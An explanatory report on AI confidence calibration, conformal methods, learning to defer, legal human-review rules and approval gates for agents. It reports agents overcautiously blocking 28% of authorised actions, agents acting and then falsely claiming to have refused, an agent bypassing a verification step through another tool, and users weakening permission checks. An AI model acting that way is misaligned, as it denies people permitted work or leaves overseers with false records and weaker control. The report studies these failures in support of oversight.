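Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so zero is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

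The simplest signal to obtain is the confidence a language model states when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and measured their Brier scores, where lower is better. Picking at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than that random baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last at 0.367. Good calibration is possible, but a buyer can't assume it from a model's accuracy or release date.

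Results on harder and longer work are worse. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence ratings fell between 90 and 100, so a threshold would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test's plain questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

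Agents also tend to overrate their chances of finishing a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), this gap on command-line tasks ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps for these two models grew to 15 and 41 points.

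The most extreme figures come from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved 10%. The selection probably exaggerates the gap, because conjectures whose chances the model overestimated were more likely to make the list. An escalation path that let a model choose its own tasks would favor overestimates in the same way.

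More reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's confidence estimates. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its confidence on logic problems before and after solving them. Its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Kaddour and colleagues similarly found that agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate success from failure better than estimates from a standard review afterwards, though the differences were not always significant. Calibration was best when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs.

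A model's average confidence can also be close to its average accuracy even when there are large errors on particular tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. Yet it was underconfident by as much as 38 points on loan applications and overconfident by as much as 27 on toxic comments. A clinic would therefore need to check calibration separately for each type of reply, such as those about dosage or appointments.

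### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Instead of asking the model to state its confidence, a developer can read the probability that it assigns to the words, or tokens, of its answer. Suppliers of commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, which also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models and measured each answer's probability, changing only the text before it. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The original prompt also made the probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising their AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC for stated confidence was 0.702 in both cases, so which signal seemed better depended on the prompt. The effect also appeared in models up to about ten times larger.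 An organisation that edits its prompt should test its threshold again, even if the model is the same.

Another option is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family to science and mathematics questions. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. A rule that released the majority answer in those cases would have released a wrong answer 48% of the time.

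A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and different models can share the same error. In an exploratory check on newer Claude models, Ding found the same overconfidence, and the two smaller models chose the same wrong answers as GPT more often than chance would explain. Agreement from a second model is therefore weaker evidence than an independent second opinion.

Combining signals can make confidence levels more accurate without improving the ranking. On 50 questions, Ding averaged the rankings from agreement, stated confidence and the model's probability that its answer was true. ECE fell to 0.13, from at least 0.30 for each signal alone, but the combination predicted correctness no better than agreement did. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training for calibration cut ECE from about 18 points to 10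 on familiar kinds of question, and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones. An 18-point error is still far too large for a threshold of 0.95.

Some organisations let the model decide when to ask for help instead of using a score, so the model applies a threshold that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions with a known accuracy and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 90% for four other models. If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate when accuracy is below 75%. Telling GPT-5-mini that cost ratio and allowing it more reasoning raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning taught Qwen3.5-9B to do the calculation perfectly when the prompt supplied the accuracy, but its score fell to about 84% when it had to estimate the accuracy itself.

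### A guarantee without trusting the score

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, offers a statistical guarantee even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and past cases determine how large the set must be.

Suppose the clinic's software labels each message urgent, routine or administrative, and the clinic knows the correct labels of 999 past messages.

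1. For each past message, the clinic takes the probability that the model gave to the right label and subtracts it from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the 999 results and takes the 950th smallest, which corresponds to a target of 95%. Say that it is 0.85.
3. For a new message, it keeps every label whose probability is at least 0.15 (1 − 0.85).
4. If one label remains, the software files the message. If more than one remains, or none, the message goes to a nurse.

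If a message had probabilities of 0.78 for routine, 0.20 for urgent and 0.02 for administrative, its set would keep two labels, routine and urgent, and the message would go to the nurse. Over many repetitions of this procedure, the set contains the right label at least 95% of the time. A poor model produces larger sets to meet this guarantee, so more messages go to the nurse.

The 95% applies to all messages together. If 600 of every 1,000 messages keep a single label and all 50 permitted failures fall among them, the software will misfile more than 8% of the messages that no person sees. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each group of patients separately.

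Conformal risk control, a later extension by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, is closer to what an escalation path needs. It limits the expected value of a chosen loss, provided that the loss is bounded and can only fall as the rule becomes more cautious. Missed cases qualify, because raising a confidence threshold never adds any. The clinic's limit of 20 wrong replies in 10,000 is a rate of 0.2%. With 1,000 past drafts, the method picks the lowest threshold that would have missed at most one error among them. With fewer than 499, it can't certify any threshold that leaves drafts unreviewed, even if it finds no missed cases at all. (Both figures assume that reviewers catch every error sent to them.)

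All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that new cases resemble past ones so closely that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new model version, a flu outbreak or a change in who writes to the clinic can violate this assumption. Some researchers have developed versions that keep adjusting as the data drift, but the guarantees of these versions are different and often weaker.

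### Learning when the person will do better

None of these methods accounts for how well the reviewer would handle the particular case. A model may be unsure about a rash in a blurred photograph, but a clinician looking at the same photograph may do no better. Learning to defer trains the routing rule on the errors of both the model and the reviewer. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed the approach in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag strengthened its mathematical basis in 2020.

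The training data must include the right answer and the person's answer for each case. The system's errors are the model's mistakes on cases it keeps plus the person's mistakes on cases it defers. Standard training methods can't minimise this total directly, because the error on each case jumps between zero and one. Mozannar and Sontag derived a smooth substitute whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and, in training, raises that option's score whenever the person was right.

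Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that it is ideal to defer whenever the person's chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the model's. This is the clinic's rule, p < h − r/L, with free reviews and h estimated separately for each case. Many versions add a fixed cost for each deferral, and setting that cost to r/L restores the full formula. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that when there are several reviewers, the comparison is with the best reviewer for the case. They also show that one common training method can lead a system to gradually stop sending cases to a specialist who is right but ranks second.

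The rule changes again when only a fixed number of cases can be reviewed. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that the system should then rank cases by how much a person's input is expected to reduce the loss, and send the top ones for review. At the clinic, with h at 0.97, reviewing a dosage reply at 0.90 confidence reduces the expected loss by $14, while reviewing a car park reply at 0.50 reduces it by $2.35. The dosage reply should go first, even though its confidence is much higher.

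Collecting reviewers' answers for training is expensive too. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual queries to experts, but it doesn't reduce the reviews needed after training. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a way to adapt the routing to a new reviewer from a small number of past decisions. Its tests used artificial experts who were always right on some categories and always wrong on the rest, so the method may work less well with people.

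Reviewers' accuracy also changes over a day as they tire or improve with practice. Mou and colleagues gave the routing system the time step and the reviewer's recent record, so that it could send fewer cases when accuracy dropped. In image-labelling tests with simulated experts modelled on three real annotators, this raised the combined system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed those annotators' actual answers, though the smallest was within the margin of error. Most of the benefit came from learning how accuracy usually changed over time. Feedback on recent answers added at most 0.36 points unless the reviewer departed from that pattern.

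When the reviewer tires, such a system hands more decisions to the AI, which reduces human oversight, and it can detect the reviewer's recovery only from the cases it still sends. An organisation that wants a person to check high-stakes outputs would do better to use the same fatigue signal to schedule a break or bring in a colleague.

A person can also provide information and leave the final answer to the model. Pugnana and colleagues give an example with four possible answers, where the model sees one of two necessary clues and the expert sees the other. Each alone is right half the time, so choosing which of them answers can't improve on that, but a model given both clues is always right. At the clinic, the assistant might ask a nurse whether the patient takes blood thinners.

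Their test on about 4,400 chest X-rays had more modest results. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, asking was no better than deferring. When the expert gave probabilities for four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about five points, with the expert consulted on 90% of images. The combination beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when the system consulted the expert on at least 95% of images, which would save a hospital very little reviewing time.

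### When does abstaining on low confidence help?

A confidence threshold helps only if lower-confidence outputs are worse. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among the remaining cases if and only if there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence in which accuracy is higher than it is above the band. There are none if expected accuracy never falls as confidence rises, though that condition is stricter than necessary. Doku presents the theorem mainly as a check to run before deployment, by dividing held-out cases into confidence bands and seeing whether accuracy rises from each band to the next.

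The check worked on 10,000 hospital encounters that a model sorted into 12 care pathways. Accuracy was 35% overall and rose with each increase in the confidence threshold, to 86% above 0.6 and 98.6% above 0.95. The scores were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.032. But the model was weak, so only 8% of encounters scored above 0.6 and 0.9% above 0.95. A hospital that automated only the encounters above 0.95 would still have to handle over 99% by hand.

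On advertising data from the company Criteo, the check detected a faulty score. With hand-set weights, 9.3% of sessions in the low-confidence group led to a purchase or similar result, compared with 6.9% in the middle group. A simple model trained on the same information put the groups in the right order. This is weaker evidence than the hospital test because the outcome was whether customers bought something, not whether the system had made a correct decision.

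Doku's main finding is that whether discarding low-confidence predictions helps depends on the reason for the uncertainty. In tests on film ratings, the confidence score was based on how many past ratings the system had. For users who were new to the system, discarding the least confident quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 stars to 1.012. When the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, discarding the least confident 10% reduced the error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021, but discarding 25% raised it to 1.035, higher than with no predictions discarded. People's tastes had changed, and the system gave high confidence to out-of-date predictions because they were based on many old ratings.

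Recalculating the thresholds on recent data did not help, because the ranking was wrong. A separate model trained to spot exceptional cases was also disappointing. Its AUROC fell from about 0.71 on old data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data. The best remedy was to train five versions of the model and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty, which lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small reversal on the way. The evidence on changing conditions comes from a single set of film ratings, and Doku ran no live trial.

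The same thing could easily happen elsewhere. If a health authority halved the recommended dose of a common drug, the clinic's assistant might have thousands of earlier replies that all gave the old dose. A score based on the amount of past data would be high for new drafts that repeated the old dose, and they would be sent without human review until someone added a trigger for the drug's name.

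## Which outputs should go to a person whatever the confidence score?

A rule triggered by a drug's name sends a clinician every draft that mentions the drug, even one with a confidence score of 0.99. Such a rule makes sense where a model can give a wrong answer a high score, as with the halved dose, or where nobody can undo the result. The law also sometimes entitles people to a human decision, however accurate the model is.

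If the possible loss is large enough, the cost formula itself justifies sending every output to a person. Suppose a patient describes chest pain and the clinic puts the loss from a wrong reply at $1 million. If a review costs $4 and the clinician catches 90% of errors, the threshold 1 − r/(cL) is 0.9999956, so a draft may skip review only if its chance of being wrong is below about 1 in 225,000. To show with 95% confidence that a group of drafts meets that standard, the clinic would have to check about 675,000 of them without finding one error. Sending every message about chest pain to a person is much cheaper.

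### The main kinds of rule

Most rules of this sort belong to one of six kinds.

1. Legal effect on someone. The output grants or refuses something that matters to a person's rights or livelihood, such as a loan, a job or insurance cover.

2. Irreversible or costly actions. The system is about to spend money, destroy data or send something that nobody can call back.

3. Danger to life. Utah's conditions for Legion, which require a handover at signs of suicidality or mania, are rules of this kind.

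4. Requests outside the approved use. If the clinic tested its assistant only on adults' messages, a question about a newborn should go to a clinician. The clinic has no evidence about the assistant's accuracy there, or about its confidence scores.

5. Conflicting or missing evidence. A patient's record lists 5 mg and the message mentions 10 mg. A model can write a fluent reply based on either figure.

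6. A request for a person. The patient may know something that the system doesn't, so the clinic shouldn't make the patient justify the request.

Rules can miss cases too. Software can recognise every call to a "delete" function, but a rule triggered by the words "chest pain" won't catch a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on her ribs. If a clinic uses a classifier to spot emergencies, the rule itself depends on a score and a threshold, and the clinic has to test that threshold for missed cases like any other.

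### Decisions that the law reserves to a person

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains.

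Three exceptions allow a company to automate the decision: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. The Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide those rights as well. The reviewer is therefore someone acting for the company, who normally steps in after the automated decision, at the person's request. Article 22 doesn't set a deadline for the review or specify the reviewer's qualifications or powers, but a right to contest would be of little use if the reviewer couldn't change the result.

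The SCHUFA case also limits what an organisation can achieve by having a person make the decision after a system calculates the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to people with poor scores, so the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this part of the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks behave.

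Suppose a bank sends every low-scoring application to an employee who refuses nearly all of them. The bank has an escalation path, but under the Court's reasoning the score may still count as the decision. The judgment doesn't settle that case, because it concerned two separate companies and the Court wanted to close a gap in which neither had to explain the score. Still, a bank that relies on human review to keep its decisions outside Article 22 should know how often its reviewers depart from the score.

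Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives human overseers power over every output of a high-risk system without requiring them to review each one. High-risk systems include many used in education and employment, and providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people a deployer assigns to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output and to stop the system safely. These powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate" for as long as the system is in use.

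The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. EU or national law can also lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A wrong match in these areas can be especially serious for the person concerned.

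Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could buy a system in November 2027 and never come under Article 14 if the design doesn't change significantly.

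California has a narrower and stricter rule for health insurance. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, counted from when they have the information they need. A written denial to the provider must include the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, and regulators can impose a penalty for each failure.

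The ban on software decisions covers refusals, delays and changes but doesn't mention approvals. This makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. But the next sentence of the bill reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, and a cautious insurer might read that as covering approvals too.

### Sorting what an agent may do

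AI agents act through software tools, so an organisation can sort their actions in advance, mainly by reversibility and reach. Reversibility is whether, and for how long, the organisation can restore the earlier state by itself. Reach is who the action affects, which may be nobody, colleagues, one outsider or thousands of people. Suppose the clinic gives its office manager an agent that orders supplies, tidies files and writes emails.

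| Action | Can the clinic undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stock list | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Allow |
| Buy $60 of returnable paper from a regular supplier | Yes, for 30 days | One supplier | Log |
| Buy $3,000 of vaccine that can't go back | No | The supplier and the clinic's budget | Ask first |
| Move a file to the recycle bin | Yes, for 30 days | Colleagues | Log |
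| Permanently delete the only copy of a rota | No | Colleagues | Ask first |
| Delete patient records or the agent's own log | No | Patients and investigators | Forbid |
| Save an email as a draft | Yes | Nobody | Log |
| Send an email to one outsider | No | One person | Ask first |
| Send an email to every patient | No | Thousands | Forbid |

Purchases, deletions and emails each appear in more than one category, so a rule for "all purchases" is too crude. "Forbid" means the agent may not act even with approval, and a member of staff has to do the job. The clinic's message assistant is an exception to the row on single emails. It may send some replies without review only because a deployment gate allows that one task, within thresholds the clinic has tested.

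AWS recommends a stricter baseline, in which an agent may read freely but needs one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages. This is safer for a new agent, but the office manager would have to approve every order for paper.

Sorting actions one at a time leaves two gaps. Spending limits should apply to the day's total as well as to each order, because fifty purchases of $60 cost as much as the vaccine. An action can also look reversible when it isn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of when agents hold back, describes agents that cancelled a flight before finding out that they couldn't book the one the user wanted instead. The agents should have waited to cancel until the replacement was available.

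### Where the rule operates

An organisation can write "ask before you delete anything" in the model's instructions, or build the rule into the software that carries out the model's requests. Instructions usually work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context) on ordinary tasks with no attacker. When the task description stated every restriction, agents complied in 98.7% of runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that rate would mean about 130 daily violations.

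If the rule is in the software, the agent can request a deletion but can't carry it out. In one AWS design, the workflow pauses, and a separate application with its own credentials restarts it after a reviewer answers. The restriction should protect the file or the bank account itself, because an agent may have several ways to reach it. Liu and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.7 bypass a required verification step by using another tool.

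The model's instructions should also include the rules. When Huang and colleagues left the restrictions out of the task, agents still finished 77.5% of runs but stayed within the restrictions in only 4.7%. An agent can't reliably follow a rule it hasn't been given, and if the rule exists only in the software, the agent will keep attempting actions the rule forbids.

Ordinary code can check an amount, a recipient or a file path, but it can't easily tell whether a patient's message contradicts the record, so that trigger needs a model of some kind. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) cites OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, coding agents in which a reviewing model can check planned actions before they run. AWS accepts a language model's assessment as one input but wants fixed rules to make the final decision. At the clinic, this would let a model hold back a purchase that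 the rules allow, but not approve one that needs the manager's sign-off.

If nobody answers an approval request in time, the safe default is for the office manager's agent to block the action, so it doesn't make the purchase, delete the file or send the email. An approval to delete a file should also no longer be valid if the file has changed since the request. Otherwise, if a colleague adds to the file and the manager approves the deletion two days after the request, the agent could delete material the manager never saw.

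Where the law reserves a decision to people, it also limits what can happen if nobody reviews the output. Once Article 14 applies, nobody can act on a face match that two people haven't confirmed, unless the exception covers it. In California, an unanswered request can't count as denied, because only a professional can deny it. An insurer that will miss the deadline must tell the provider and the patient in writing why, and when it expects to decide. The bill allows a delay for missing information, an expert's opinion or a further examination, but doesn't list a shortage of reviewers as a reason.

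### Will the model ask for help by itself?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the model often doesn't stop when it needs a person. Stopping would be most useful when evidence is conflicting or missing.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted several necessary facts in each. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which answered only if a question was about one of those facts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it was given all the facts, and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3% and asked about only 14% of those facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. The benchmark includes only tasks that were almost impossible to solve without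 asking, so the drop would be smaller in everyday work.

Part of the trouble is that many gaps become visible only after work has begun, so a single "any questions?" at the start isn't enough. On the database tasks, Claude asked about 11% of the gaps when it couldn't look at the data and 61% when it could.

Agents ask least about what they are allowed to do. *AM-Bench*, which included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated what would happen if every agent that asked a question received full information. When the goal was missing, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the restrictions were missing, compliance would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because so few agents asked. How often agents asked depended more on the harness, the software around the agent, than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. An organisation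 that changes its harness may therefore change how often its agent asks for help, even with the same model.

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask about the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. Agents were no more likely to hold back when the task would change something than when it only called for a report. When a warning sign came up during the work, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen it. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then claimed to have refused, which would leave a supervisor with a false record.

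A model also has to look for warning signs before it can react to them. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) offered four models optional safety evidence before a deployment decision. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it almost every time, while OpenAI's older o3 skipped it most often. All four explained their choices as if they had weighed consequences and probabilities. But raising the stated likelihood of a problem from 10% to 70% changed their inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points, much less than changing the problem's severity did.

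Serdar and Mertayak, of the company AgentDock, found the opposite error. They showed models a proposed workplace action with the evidence for it and asked whether it should proceed. Across 30 model configurations, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. In one scenario, based on an Australian scheme that issued unlawful debt notices, all 30 configurations correctly stopped the notices. When the researchers wrote a similar case in which signed checks confirmed that the debt was lawful, 24 of the 30 still stopped the action. The models seem to have reacted to the resemblance to the unlawful scheme and overlooked the checks.

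These results can be reconciled. In *SteerBench-Work*, somebody has already picked out the moment of decision and laid out the evidence, so the model only has to judge. In the other agent tests, it must also notice, in the middle of a task, that there is something to judge. Serdar and Mertayak also cite an earlier benchmark, UnderSpecBench, in which agents with unclear instructions crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favours a separate check on each proposed action over relying on the agent to interrupt itself, if the organisation can tolerate needless escalations.

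Training can improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models to ask about every query or to ask vaguely. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. With a smaller model, it beat the strongest rival on three question-answering tests. However, Liu and colleagues found that newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

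According to TechRadar, Anthropic found that Claude stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it stops about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Those figures don't measure how often it should have stopped and didn't. The clinic should answer the agent's questions, but it shouldn't remove a rule because the agent usually asks.

### Too many rules

Rules that override the score can overwhelm reviewers. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and a broad rule can come close to that. Suppose 3,000 of the clinic's 10,000 daily drafts mention a medicine. Reviewing them all would take 150 hours a day, and the clinic's seven clinicians have 56 hours between them. Most of those drafts might only confirm that a prescription is ready to collect.

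The rules should be few, and each should be tied to a consequence. A rule that sends clinicians any draft that states or changes a dose might cover 400 drafts and take 20 hours. The 0.95 threshold already sends 1,000 drafts to clinicians, who can review 1,120. If 100 of the 400 dosage drafts score below 0.95 anyway, the rule adds 300, and the total of 1,300 is 180 more than the clinicians can review. Because the dosage drafts must be reviewed whatever their score, the clinic would have to lower the threshold for harmless subjects, such as parking, until it had freed 180 reviews.

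The clinic can also check whether a rule is worth its cost. At $4 a review, 400 reviews cost $1,600 a day. If a wrong dose costs $200, the rule pays for itself when reviewers correct at least eight wrong doses a day, or 2% of the outputs they review. The chest-pain rule guards against a loss of $1 million, so one correction in 250,000 reviews would cover its cost, and the clinic would have no reason to drop it after a long run without a correction.

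That calculation can't justify skipping a review that the law requires. If a California insurer has more denials than its physicians can examine, it has to hire more physicians or deny less often.

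## Does the person who receives the case catch the error?

Even when the drafts that need review reach a clinician, the clinician may approve one that is wrong. An organisation can measure its reviewers' error rate as it measures the model's. The two useful figures are the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop, and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that they reject or make worse.

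With a threshold of 0.95, the hypothetical clinic sends 1,000 drafts a day to clinicians, and 140 of those contain an error that matters. Another 60 wrong drafts go out unreviewed. Patients receive those 60 plus any of the 140 that the clinicians miss.

| Catch rate | Errors stopped | Errors approved | Errors reaching patients, including the 60 unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 | 0 | 60 |
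| 90% | 126 | 14 | 74 |
| 50% | 70 | 70 | 130 |
| 13.6% | 19 | 121 | 181 |

A case that went to a clinician doesn't count as missed, even if the clinician approved the error. A clinic that counted only missed cases would therefore report 60 missed cases on every row of the table. The lowest catch rate in the table comes from a 2026 experiment with software testers, and clinicians might do much better. But the clinic won't know which row applies to it until it measures its own catch rate.

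### What an approval rate can tell

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after repeated requests.

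A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and if 97% of them are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%. Interpreting the rate therefore requires knowing roughly how many of the requests are bad. At the clinic, 14% of the escalated drafts are wrong. If clinicians approved 97% of 1,000 escalated drafts, they would reject 30 and so stop at most 30 of the 140 errors. If they reviewed 1,000 drafts picked at random, about 20 would be wrong, and they could approve 97% and still catch every error.

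Users treat plans very differently from single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That makes it hard to argue that users simply trust Claude with everything, but it doesn't prove that they find more errors in plans. A plan involves larger choices than a single command, and users may reject it because they would rather do the job another way.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. These users have in effect changed which actions get escalated, without approval from anyone at a deployment gate. A company can prevent this because Claude Code lets administrators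 set the permission mode for everyone.

### An experiment with one dangerous command

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study was about.

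Testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
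| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have let 110 commands through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. The testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, below their overall rate of 13.6%. Those commands seem to have been harder for people too, and a second check adds much less protection when it fails on the same cases as the first.

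With more than 1,000 testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. It is less certain how far the result applies elsewhere. The testers may have been less careful than a developer at work because their own projects were not at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The study also covers only one product and one kind of decision, a quick yes or no to a line of code, whereas a clinician at the clinic spends three minutes on a draft.

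Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but so may differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. Randomizing the command's position would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

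The experiment also measured only how often the classifier blocked harmful actions, not how often it blocked harmless ones. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the second rate. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, which is more useful when it can run for hours without interruption. It reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes.

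Data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session.

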